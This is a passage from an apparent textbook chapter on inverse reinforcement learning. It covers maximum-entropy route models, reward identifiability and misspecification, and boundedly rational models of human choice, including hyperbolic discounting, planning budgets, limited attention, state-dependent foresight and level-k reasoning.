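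But very different behaviour can produce the same totals. A model could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles for 136 miles. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore chose the most random distribution over routes that matches the totals:

P(route) = exp(θ·f) / sum of exp(θ·f) over all routes

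This is the Boltzmann formula with whole routes as the options and beta absorbed into θ. To fit θ, the modeller raises the log probability of the recorded routes step by step, and the gradient, which gives the direction of each step, has a simple form:

gradient = observed feature counts − feature counts expected under the model

In the commuter example, the weight of a minute is fixed at −0.5 and only the weight of passing the bakery is learned. She passed it on 80% of mornings. With a weight of zero, the model predicts 25%, so the gradient is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 and the weight goes up. Fitting stops when the model also predicts 80%, which happens at a bonus worth 4.9 minutes. This is slightly above the earlier 4.8 because the model gives some probability to route C.

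A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination and computes, for each road segment, the total weight of all the ways to finish the trip from there. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each segment, which is used to calculate the feature counts.

Treating whole routes as options gives different predictions from applying the Boltzmann rule at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, while the junction-level rule gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the other two. They object that equally good routes should be equally likely. For the commuter whose route A splits around a small park, the junction-level rule keeps A at 25%, while the whole-route model raises it to 40%. Neither rule is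 right in general, because the correct prediction depends on whether drivers regard the branches as separate options.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described the more than 300,000 road segments on their map with 22 features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and type of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the models on 20% of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

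| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward that makes the recorded routes better than the alternatives by a clear margin, without modelling noise. On a geometric average, the maximum-entropy model gave the routes drivers took about 2.9 times the probability that the junction-level rule gave them. To the team's knowledge, this route problem was the largest IRL problem studied as of 2008. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning the penalties for different roads and turns, and comparatively little came from the choice between the two noise models.

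Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to a network of 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Their method uses a noisy policy close to the recorded route and assumes drivers take the best available path beyond a chosen horizon. A horizon of one step gives the Bayesian rule, and an infinite horizon gives maximum entropy. They chose the horizon based on accuracy and the computation required, so it isn't evidence of how far ahead drivers plan.

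*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that a reward model with 360 million parameters predicted 49.6% of car trips worldwide exactly, up from 42.8% with Google's existing hand-designed costs. That is a relative gain of 15.9%, and the gain for two-wheelers was 24.1%. The type of reward again mattered more than the decision rule. In tests on a smaller set of cities, the three noisy rules scored between 49.9% and 50.3% for cars with the most flexible reward. With the simplest linear reward, the best of them scored 45.5%.

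These trips come from people using the app's navigation, so the app's suggestions probably influenced some of the routes. The old costs should have benefited most from this influence, so it doesn't explain the learned reward's gain over them. But it does make the learned reward harder to interpret as what drivers want.

Learning a reward has a practical advantage here because trips have different destinations. A single reward for each road segment and turn works for all destinations, and a standard search algorithm can compute the best route from these rewards. A table of policies would need separate entries for every destination, which would multiply its size by the number of states, here 200 million.

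### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Even with unlimited data and the correct decision rule, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Assuming that the agent's choices are noisy excludes some of them. Under Boltzmann rationality, a reward of zero predicts that the commuter uses all routes equally, which her record contradicts. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that constant rewards can't explain all behaviour in maximum-entropy models either.

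Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, if and only if three kinds of change turn one into the other. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

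γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. If the modeller adds five points for driving onto a bridge on route A and subtracts five for driving off it, the route's total reward stays the same (without discounting). Someone who looked only at the reward for the first half of the drive might still conclude that the commuter likes bridges.

The third change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose route B has a level crossing that is closed half the time, and she can't see it before choosing a route. One reward gives B −5 when the crossing is open and −15 when it is closed, and another swaps these numbers. Both give B an average of −10, so they predict the same choices.

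All three changes are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. But if the railway shuts down and the crossing stays open, B is worth −5 under one reward and −15 under the other. Since A is worth −12, the best route is B under the first reward and A under the second.

Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.8 now or wait one step for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9. A shaped version of this reward gives the agent 0.9 when it decides to wait and nothing afterwards, which doesn't change any of its choices. With γ = 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.5 under the original reward, so the agent should take the 0.8, but waiting is still worth 0.9 under the shaped reward.

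Skalse and Abate show that, under every standard decision rule, the reward a modeller infers may give the wrong optimal policies after the discount factor or the effects of actions change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. They show that observing such an agent pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. For the commuter, this could mean watching her both before and after the railway shuts. Without such data, the modeller needs a criterion for choosing among the policies implied by the rewards that still fit the observations, and Lazzati and Metelli propose one.

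### When the assumed rule is wrong

So far the modeller has known the decision rule, but Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the assumed rule can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Let f be the rule the modeller assumes and g the rule the agent follows. Each maps a reward to a policy. An agent with reward R₁ has the policy g(R₁), and the modeller looks for a reward R₂ with f(R₂) = g(R₁). The assumed rule f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every such R₂ is equivalent to R₁. The definition also requires that the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one when the agent does follow f, that f and g differ, and that f can produce every policy that g produces.

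The answer depends on whether two rewards count as equivalent when they have the same optimal policies or, by the stricter standard, only when they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed rule | Finds the right optimal policies | Finds the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the agent takes every optimal action and no others | Never |
| Boltzmann | If the agent takes the best action most often in every state, and every action sometimes | If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with any beta |
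| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

Maximum causal entropy is a relative of Ziebart's model in which the agent maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

The table shows why habit matters. Suppose the commuter cares only about time, but habit leads her to take A on 40% of mornings and B on the rest. Fitting a Boltzmann model with beta at 0.5 gives B an advantage of 0.8 minutes. The true advantage is two minutes, but the estimate still favours the right route. If habit makes her take A on 80% of mornings, the estimate favours A, even though B is still better for her. Assuming Boltzmann rationality therefore still identifies the better option under many kinds of error, but not when a systematic deviation changes the most common choice.

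When the modeller infers the whole reward, a wrong beta changes only the reward's scale, so the ranking stays the same. A wrong beta can change the ranking when part of the reward is fixed in advance. If each minute is fixed at −1, a beta of 0.5 gives the commuter a bonus of 4.8 minutes for A, and a beta of 2 gives 2.7. When roadworks increase the gap between the routes to four minutes, A is still the better route with the first bonus, but B is better with the second.

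Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly all behavioural models fail even the weaker standard if the modeller is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to. They find the result for discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The proof is about whether the optimal policies are exactly equal given unlimited data, and they expect a small error in either assumption to have only a limited effect.

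An example from Google Maps shows how a learned reward can compensate for a mistake about the environment. In Nottingham, the app sent drivers on a detour because a large gate made it seem that a road might sometimes be closed. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers used the road regularly. According to Barnes, the IRL model corrected the routes by placing a large positive reward on that stretch. This improved the suggestions, but it doesn't mean that people enjoy driving past the gate. The reward is still useful for predicting routes, but it could mislead a planner who used it to decide which roads people like.

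Skalse and Abate's results cover only exponential discounting, and they suggest analysing hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory next. In the earlier preference reversal between rewards of 10 and 15, a modeller who assumes optimal choice with γ = 0.9 has to conclude from the choice at short delays that the larger reward is worth less than 12.3 to the person, and from the choice at long delays that it is worth more. The modeller must therefore treat one of the choices as a mistake, although a hyperbolic discounter would make the same two choices every time.

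### An agent with two systems

Alexander Peysakhovich built a simulated agent to show what such errors can do to someone who is trying to help. In Peysakhovich (2019), *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, the agent is on a diet and chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. Its impulsive "system 1" has a reward of 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale. Its deliberate "system 2" has −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

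r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(best action for system 1) − r₁(a))

where ψ is the cost of self-control. The donut is worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the agent eats the kale if ψ is at most 2. If it will eat the snack later, the limit rises, because system 1 discounts the future more. With discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99, a delay of one period raises it to 3.3 and a delay of two periods to 5.4. An agent with ψ = 5 therefore takes a donut that is available now, but commits to kale for two periods ahead.

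Peysakhovich then put this agent on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie. If the agent starts far enough from the donut, it detours around the donut to reach the smoothie. In one version, system 1 ignores that system 2 will exercise self-control later, and the agent stays very far from the donut. In the other, system 1 accounts for this later self-control, and the agent passes one step from the donut.

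Given 50 simulated walks from every starting square and the true discount factors, standard IRL inferred that both versions of the agent like donuts. The agent eats the donut when it starts next to it, and a model with a single reward and optimal planning can explain that only by giving the donut a positive reward. An assistant relying on this result might offer the agent a donut when the alternative was nothing, making its diet harder to keep.

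IRL recovered the rewards well when it assumed the correct two-system rule, but gave mixed results when it assumed the wrong version. The version in which system 1 anticipates self-control got the order of preferences right even for the agent whose system 1 doesn't anticipate it, but the reverse combination got the order wrong. So adding a human weakness to the decision rule doesn't guarantee better estimates of the rewards if the details are wrong.

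Standard IRL misreads this agent only if system 2 represents what the agent really wants, an assumption Peysakhovich states openly. Someone who thinks the pleasure of eating donuts should also count would say IRL got part of the answer right. IRL's clearer failure is that a single reward with exponential discounting can't explain why the agent avoids donuts at a distance but eats them up close.

### What the record leaves out

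Even with the right decision rule, a modeller can infer the wrong reward by misunderstanding the person's situation. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe problems with actions, information and long-term plans.

A modeller who wrongly believes that a person could have taken an option will infer that they didn't want it. If route B is closed to the commuter's van and the modeller doesn't know this, her choices will look like a perfect preference for A. With video and text, the modeller must also decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who reflexively hits back when attacked. Whether the blow is evidence about his values depends on mental processes that a camera can't record.

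Missing information has similar effects. A person who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a model that assumes they remember it will infer that they enjoy resetting it.

Procrastination combines a wrong decision rule with a long-term goal. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an agent, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. An optimal agent would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, IRL that assumed optimal choice with random noise was very confident that the task was worth less to Alice than the effort it took. When she finished it, the estimate jumped back to about where it had started, since only a high level of noise could explain the whole sequence.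 A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care about the task.

The data may also end before a plan reaches its goal. A website can record a student reading course notes every evening without recording the exam or the internship that followed. Even a complete record may not correct the model. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy the task predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a small error in how it represents the plan can reduce its accuracy to below 99%. A modeller who selects for accuracy will then choose the wrong reward.

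Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect enough detail to favour the right model, since a person who works towards a goal does the boring task differently from one who enjoys it. But they point out that in the history of language modelling, models that predicted each word from the preceding ones predicted text better than models built on tree structures, even though linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have such a structure.

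## Building known human limits into the decision rule

One way to avoid inferring the wrong reward is to write a more accurate decision rule. The modeller still represents what people want as a reward function, but replaces optimal planning with a procedure that has stated limits, such as looking only a few steps ahead or leaving out some of the cars on the road. Economists and psychologists call choice under limits of knowledge, time, attention or computation *bounded rationality*. Like a model of an optimal agent, such a model can use the reward to predict behaviour in new situations, but it can also reproduce some systematic deviations from optimal behaviour. The modeller has to get the limit right, though, because a slightly wrong version can reverse the inferred preferences, as in the case of Peysakhovich's dieting agent.

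### Stopping at good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described a person who sets a satisfactory level and takes the first option that reaches it. He later called this *satisficing*. Suppose someone selling a car receives offers of 6, 8 and 9, one after another, and considering each offer takes time and trouble she values at 1.5. If she accepts the first offer above 7, she considers two offers and nets 8 − 3 = 5. If she waits for all three, she gets the best price but nets only 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

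The result depends on the threshold. If she had held out for more than 8.5, she would also have netted 4.5. *Resource rationality*, the view that people use the procedure that does best after accounting for the time and effort it takes, is one account of where thresholds come from. Suppose offers keep coming and each is equally likely to be 6, 8 or 9.

| Rule | Average price | Average looks | Net if a look costs 1.5 | Net if a look costs 2 |
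|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 7.67 | 1 | 6.17 | 5.67 |
| Take the first above 7 | 8.50 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 5.50 |
| Take the first above 8.5 | 9.00 | 3 | 4.50 | 3.00 |

When each look costs 1.5, the threshold of 7 is narrowly the best of the three, but at a cost of 2, a resource-rational seller drops it and accepts the first offer.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue instead that people rely on simple rules which they have not optimised at all. To find the best threshold, the seller would need to know the odds of each offer and do a harder calculation than the one she was trying to avoid. She may instead use 7 because a neighbour got 7 for a similar car. Such a rule can work very well in the environment it suits. If the cost of a look rises from 1.5 to 2, a seller with a fixed rule keeps rejecting offers of 6, which a seller with an optimised threshold would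 start to accept. This difference may fade with time, because Simon's seller also lowers her threshold when satisfactory offers are hard to find.

Resource rationality has a practical advantage for predicting behaviour in new situations. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, argue that machine learning still assumes near-optimal choice because this assumption supports algorithms that handle large problems and make general predictions. A limit derived from costs keeps some of this generality, because the modeller can work out how behaviour should change when the costs do. If the rule isn't derived from costs, the modeller has to find out separately when people switch to another rule.

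### Planners who discount inconsistently

Since a hyperbolic discounter can change their mind as rewards get closer, a decision rule for plans of several steps has to specify what the planner expects to do later. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, compare two answers. In both, the planner values an action a that lies d steps in the future as

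EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the reward, k sets how steeply the planner discounts, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the planner expects to take there. A *naive* planner predicts a′ by weighing the options as they look from today, at delay d + 1. A *sophisticated* planner predicts a′ by setting the delay back to zero, which is how she will weigh the options when she gets there. Both then choose their current action by the Boltzmann rule.

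Suppose a donut shop worth 10 is six steps down the road, a vegetarian café worth 15 is two steps beyond it, and k is 1. These are the rewards and delays of the earlier preference reversal, so a naive planner sets out for the café but goes into the donut shop once she is a step away from it. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would do the same on the direct road, so she considers a detour around the shop. If the detour takes one extra step, the café is worth 15/10 = 1.50 from the start, more than the donut's 1.43, and she takes the detour. If it takes two extra steps, the café is worth 1.36, and she heads for the donut shop from the start.

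An agent's path can reveal more than its final choice. In one scenario from Evans and colleagues, a walker called Alice sets off towards a café but ends up in a donut shop, although another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch. Their program tries many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and planner types, and computes the probability of each given her path. If Alice knows where everything is, either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the donut shop, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donut.

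In another test, the walker visits the donut shop twice and the café once. A model without inconsistent discounting infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, because the walker took a long way round to get there, which suggests they were avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who judged the same three episodes, 27 (54%) also inferred a preference for the café. That is too few to establish that most people would agree, but it shows that many don't simply count visits. Another 120 people, who knew that the walker had accurate information and usually went to the café, rated temptation as the best explanation of both kinds of path.

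These experiments compare the program's judgements about a fictional walker with those of people, so they don't test whether the model predicts what real people do near donut shops. People may be good at explaining everyday behaviour, but they may also share a mistaken theory of it.

### A hidden budget for computation

Some options are easy to choose once found but hard to find. Suppose two shortcuts each save a driver five minutes. One starts at the next junction, and she can discover the other only by comparing routes six turns ahead. A Boltzmann model gives both the same probability, because its probabilities depend only on each option's true value. But if she looks six turns ahead on 30% of trips and two turns ahead on the rest, she will take the hidden shortcut on at most 30% of trips, however much she values her time.

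Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model this limit as a hidden budget b, the number of steps for which the agent's planning procedure runs before it has to act:

π(a|s) = sum over b of P(b) × π_b(a|s)

Here π_b is the policy of an agent with budget b, and P(b) is the probability that the agent being modelled has that budget. The modeller fits P(b) together with the reward. This would normally be slow, because the planner would have to run once for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues use *anytime* algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. A 20-step search computes the one-step, two-step and three-step results along the way, so a single run also gives the predictions for all the smaller budgets.

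The budget model was tested on simulated agents in a maze with five exits. Each agent examined the positions it could reach within its budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps, scored them by a rough rule based on the distance and reward of the exits, and moved towards the best ones with some randomness. The budget model correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with a fixed budget of 20. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's fitted betas did not differ significantly between the five agents, although the agents' planning differed greatly.

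The test favoured the budget model because the agents followed exactly the procedure it assumes. The rivals were also weak, as both were right less often than random guessing among four directions, which would be right 25% of the time. Results on human behaviour are more informative. Jacob and colleagues report that their model matches or beats Boltzmann models at predicting chess moves and at interpreting descriptions in a game about colours. The inferred budgets correlated with players' skill and task difficulty, as they should if they measure how much thinking a person did. In the colour game, the budget counts rounds of reasoning about the other player, a common limit in models of strategic play.

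### Limited attention

A driver can also plan perfectly well but leave something out. Banerjee and colleagues build on a theory called *value-guided construal*, in which a person selects a few objects from the scene and then plans as if nothing else existed. The value of attending to a set of objects C is

value(C) = return of the plan based on C, carried out in the real situation − number of objects in C

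A driver is overtaking a car on the highway while a second car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the side. A plan that considers both moving cars might have a return of 90, and also considering the parked car doesn't change that. A plan that considers only the car ahead might have a return of 60, because it risks a collision. Subtracting one point per object considered gives values of 88 for the two moving cars, 87 for all three and 59 for the car ahead alone. The driver picks a set with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so she considers only the two moving cars about 73% of the time and all three about 27%.

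This is a resource-rational model, and Gigerenzer's objection applies to it. To decide what to ignore, the driver would have to know how well she would do with each possible selection of cars, including selections of cars she hasn't looked at. The number of selections also grows quickly, reaching 32,768 in a scene with 15 vehicles. In realistic traffic scenes, Banerjee and colleagues considered only selections of a single vehicle.

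The model also includes biases, because people don't attend only to what matters. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may tend to overlook ice. A bias of −10 towards ice lowers the value of a selection by 10 for each patch of ice it contains.

To test how standard IRL models such a driver, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 drives on a small grid. The driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for hitting a parked car and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice carried no penalty, but a car on it slipped sideways with probability 0.4. The driver had a bias of −10 towards ice and drove over two icy patches between the cones about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues gave the IRL method the true rewards and used it to fit a bonus for driving on ice between cones, the amount of noise and the discount factor. The best-fitting policy drove over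 the first patch but largely avoided the second. It was also much noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes missed the goal.

A bonus can make ice attractive, but the planner in standard IRL still accounts for the risk of slipping in everything it does next. The simulated driver never considered that risk. So the wrong decision rule can lead to bad predictions as well as a wrong reward, even in the situation where the modeller collected the data. A more flexible reward might have reproduced the paths better but would have been even harder to interpret as something the driver wanted.

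When Banerjee and colleagues fitted the correct model to 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered the biases towards ice and cones well, but the bias towards parked cars was harder to recover. A driver loses 10 points for overlooking a cone in her way, so a bias of −20 is enough to make her overlook it. She loses 100 points for overlooking a parked car in her way, so she still attends to it with a bias of −50. If the parked car is out of her way, attending to it doesn't change her driving. Her behaviour is therefore weak evidence about this bias in either case.

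In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three other biases concerning how vehicles moved relative to the driver. The drivers were again simulated, so the model still needs testing on people. It also assumes that a driver chooses what to attend to once, at the start of a drive, which can't be right for someone who notices a child stepping into the road.

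### Foresight that changes with the situation

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a limit on human behaviour using records of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The pedestrians had 30 seconds to reach the top of a map, and could move in four directions or wait. The drivers could accelerate, brake, change lanes or do nothing, and scored points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed. Collisions ended 72% of the drives.

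They started with *adversarial IRL*, which alternates between training a reward and training a policy. A classifier learns to tell the policy's actions from the person's, and the part of the classifier that scores actions serves as the reward. The policy then learns to collect more of this reward, which makes its actions harder to tell from the person's. In the standard version, the policy takes all future rewards into account, with discounting.

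Kim and colleagues instead trained four policies for each person. All four share one reward, but they differ in how many steps of it they add up explicitly: 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians, and 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps for drivers, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A learned estimate, called a critic, stands in for everything beyond that point. A further network, the router, reads the current state and assigns a probability to each depth:

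π(a|s) = sum over h of P(h|s) × π_h(a|s)

Suppose the two-step policy steps forward with probability 80% and the ten-step policy with probability 30%. If the router gives them weights of 70% and 30% next to a car, the combined policy steps forward 65% of the time. If it gives them weights of 20% and 80% on the pavement, the combined policy steps forward 40% of the time. Jacob's hidden budget has almost the same form, except that its probabilities depend on the agent rather than the state.

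The researchers held out 8 of 40 shared maps and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios from fitting and used them only to test predictions. Accuracy is the share of held-out actions that matched the model's most likely action. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the action taken, so lower is better. The outcome gap is the average absolute difference between a person's success rate and their model's success rate in *rollouts*, in which the fitted policy acts step by step and its own actions determine the states that follow. Success means reaching the top of the map or overtaking every car.

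| Model | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian log loss | Pedestrian outcome gap | Highway accuracy | Highway log loss | Highway outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.280 | 0.629 | 4.42 | 0.123 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 2.11 | 0.191 | 0.654 | 2.68 | 0.131 |
| Depth weights fixed in each episode | 0.617 | 1.66 | 0.188 | 0.675 | 1.74 | 0.128 |
| Depth weights vary with the state | 0.647 | 1.58 | 0.178 | 0.718 | 1.51 | 0.119 |
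| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.794 | 0.62 | 0.141 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 0.485 | 1.17 | 0.514 | 0.794 | 0.67 | 0.146 |

State-dependent foresight improved accuracy over standard adversarial IRL by about ten percentage points for pedestrians and nine for drivers. Much of this gain doesn't depend on the state. For pedestrians, a single fixed foresight depth of five steps accounts for about six of the ten points. For drivers, a fixed depth accounts for less than three of the nine, and letting the depth vary within an episode adds more than four.

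Behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action in each recorded state, was even more accurate. But on the highway, people did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out moments, so always predicting "do nothing" would be as accurate as behaviour cloning and more accurate than every model with a reward.

A more serious problem is that the model with state-dependent foresight often picks the right action, but its probabilities are too extreme to use as forecasts. Standard adversarial IRL has a log loss of 15.67, which means it typically gave the action the pedestrian took a probability of about one in six million, because it was often nearly certain of a different action. The model with state-dependent foresight scores 1.58, which is far better, but giving each of the five actions a probability of 20% would score almost as well, at 1.61. Using only the overall frequency of each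 action would score about 0.77 on the highway and at most 1.27 on the pedestrian task.

In rollouts, behaviour cloning left slightly larger outcome gaps than the model with state-dependent foresight. Kim and colleagues don't interpret the gaps for pedestrians as differences between the models, because each person had only eight held-out episodes. They calculate that with so few episodes, even a model with exactly the right success rate would show an average gap of 0.122.

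The direction of the errors is more informative, because chance differences between individual people largely average out. The participants succeeded in 52% of the held-out crossings, compared with 79% for standard adversarial IRL, 60% for the model with state-dependent foresight and 38% for behaviour cloning. Unlimited foresight therefore makes the modelled pedestrians succeed far too often, and limiting it removes most of the excess. Cloning succeeds too rarely, although it predicts single actions best. On the highway, participants overtook every car in 14.6% of held-out drives. A policy that never did so would have a gap of 0.146, and cloning's gap of 0.141 is barely better.

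The time-to-collision rule is closest to Gigerenzer's view. It uses three thresholds and a small table of action frequencies, with no reward or planning. On both tasks, its log loss is lower than that of every model with a reward. But in rollouts its pedestrians almost never get across, so it would be useless for simulating a whole crossing.

It is less clear what the depths mean. Kim and colleagues point out that with a perfect critic, a policy's estimate of how much better one action is than another would be the same on average at every depth. Depth makes a difference because the critic learns from limited experience. Depth therefore measures how far the policy relies on observed rewards rather than on a learned estimate, which is not quite the same as how far ahead a person looks. The researchers also fitted the router directly to people's actions, so it would favour whichever policy best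 predicts those actions in a given state, even if the policies differed for some reason other than foresight.

Some of the depth estimates also change when the researchers repeat the training with different random starting values. They measured how much each person's average depth shifts when a vehicle is near. The correlation between the shifts from two training runs was 0.75 for pedestrians but only 0.17 to 0.28 for drivers, so a driver with a large shift in one run could easily have a small one in the next.

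The researchers average three runs and find that drivers who score higher for impulsive action on a questionnaire tend to have larger shifts (correlation 0.29). After controlling for the risk and difficulty of the situations each driver met, the correlation falls to 0.23 and is no longer statistically significant. These results may justify further study of groups, but they don't support describing an individual driver as short-sighted.

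Adding the limit changed the inferred rewards much less than it changed the predictions. The rewards from the standard model and the state-dependent model had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. The correlation between two runs of the state-dependent model was only slightly higher, at 0.80 and 0.87. Nobody knows these people's true rewards, so this agreement can't show that either model inferred them correctly.

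### Choosing among limits

A modeller choosing among several limits can start by comparing them on held-out data. These data should contain whole situations, such as new maps, because consecutive moments of one drive are nearly identical. It also helps to include a version with the limit switched off and a forecast that uses only overall frequencies. Kim and colleagues' comparison with a single fixed depth shows how much of the gain comes from truncation alone, and comparison with the frequency forecast shows how far the model remains from a usable forecast. Held-out data matter especially because a model with an extra limit usually has more parameters. On the highway, the state-dependent model had about four times as many as standard adversarial IRL.

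If the purpose is to learn something about the person, the modeller should check that the method can recover known parameters, as well as checking its predictions. This means simulating agents with chosen parameter values, fitting the model to their behaviour and comparing the estimates with the chosen values. For example, if the method can't recover the parked-car bias from simulated drivers who follow the model exactly, there is little reason to trust its estimate of that bias for a real driver.

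Passing a recovery test doesn't guarantee a stable estimate. With the four policies held fixed, Kim and colleagues' router recovered the ranking of people's depth shifts from simulated behaviour with a correlation of 0.90. But on the highway, retraining the policies changed the ranking of the real drivers almost completely. A recovery test therefore needs to repeat every fitting step that could change the estimate.

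Neither check helps when two limits predict the same choices. In Evans and colleagues' scenario, a walker who takes the long way round to the vegetarian café may be avoiding the donut shop. Or the walker may have been heading to a noodle shop on the way, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. When people didn't know what the walker knew, they gave the second kind of explanation more often. The path is the same in both cases, so watching it again won't help. Telling the walker that the noodle shop is closed would distinguish the two explanations, because only someone avoiding donuts would still take the long way.

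Limited foresight and hyperbolic discounting are also easy to confuse. Someone who takes a reward of 10 after one period instead of 15 after three may discount hyperbolically, or may plan only two periods ahead and never consider the larger reward. Raising the later reward from 15 to 100 distinguishes the two explanations. The discounter now waits, because the later reward is worth 100/4 = 25 to them and the earlier one only 5. The planner with two periods of foresight still takes the 10. If the modeller has only the original choices, it is safest to keep both models and check whether their forecasts differ in the situations that matter.

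## Predicting play in games without assuming equilibrium

The limits described so far concern a person who decides alone. When several people choose at the same time, each person's best action depends on what the others will do. Assuming that a person chooses optimally is therefore not enough to predict her action. We also need to know what she believes about the others.

Game theorists usually fill this gap by assuming that all players choose optimally and correctly anticipate one another. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Each policy is a *best response*, meaning it does best given how the others act. The assumption can fail because people misjudge what others will do or respond imperfectly to what they expect.

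### Two thirds of the average

Suppose each player in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so there is no point in guessing above 67. If everyone realises this, the average can't exceed 67 either, and there is no point in guessing above 44. Twelve rounds of this reasoning bring the limit below 1. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

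A player who reasons for only a step or two doesn't reach the equilibrium. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all and might pick any number, and such guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this average and chooses 33. A level-2 player expects the others to choose 33 and picks 22.

Nagel (1995) ran this game in classrooms for *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, with 15 to 18 people per session and a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. In the first round the average guess was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so a level-2 player would have come close to winning, and a player who followed the equilibrium would have lost.

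Nagel also ran sessions with other multipliers. With one half, the first two levels choose 25 and 12.5, and the average guess was 27. With four thirds, they choose 67 and 89, and the average was 60, although the only equilibria are for everyone to choose 0 or everyone to choose 100. Any player who pays attention to the multiplier would shift in these directions, so the averages alone are weak evidence for levels. The clustering of the guesses is better evidence. With multipliers of one half and two thirds, almost half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, with few in between, and at most 10% were at level 3 or beyond. The remaining guesses fit the levels less well. With two thirds, for example, 10% of guesses were above 67.

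Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. When the multiplier was below 1, guesses fell towards the equilibrium, but the players don't seem to have reasoned more deeply. Two steps of reasoning lead to a guess of 16 when players start from the previous average of 36.7 instead of 50. Measured from each previous average, the most common depth stayed at two steps in every round. Nagel prefers a simpler explanation, that players adjust in whichever direction would have served them better last time. A policy model of this game therefore needs the previous round's result in its state.

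### Levels as a mixture of policies

A *level-k model* turns this idea into a policy for any game. The modeller specifies how level 0 behaves, often as random choice, and defines level k as the best response to level k − 1. The prediction for a population is then

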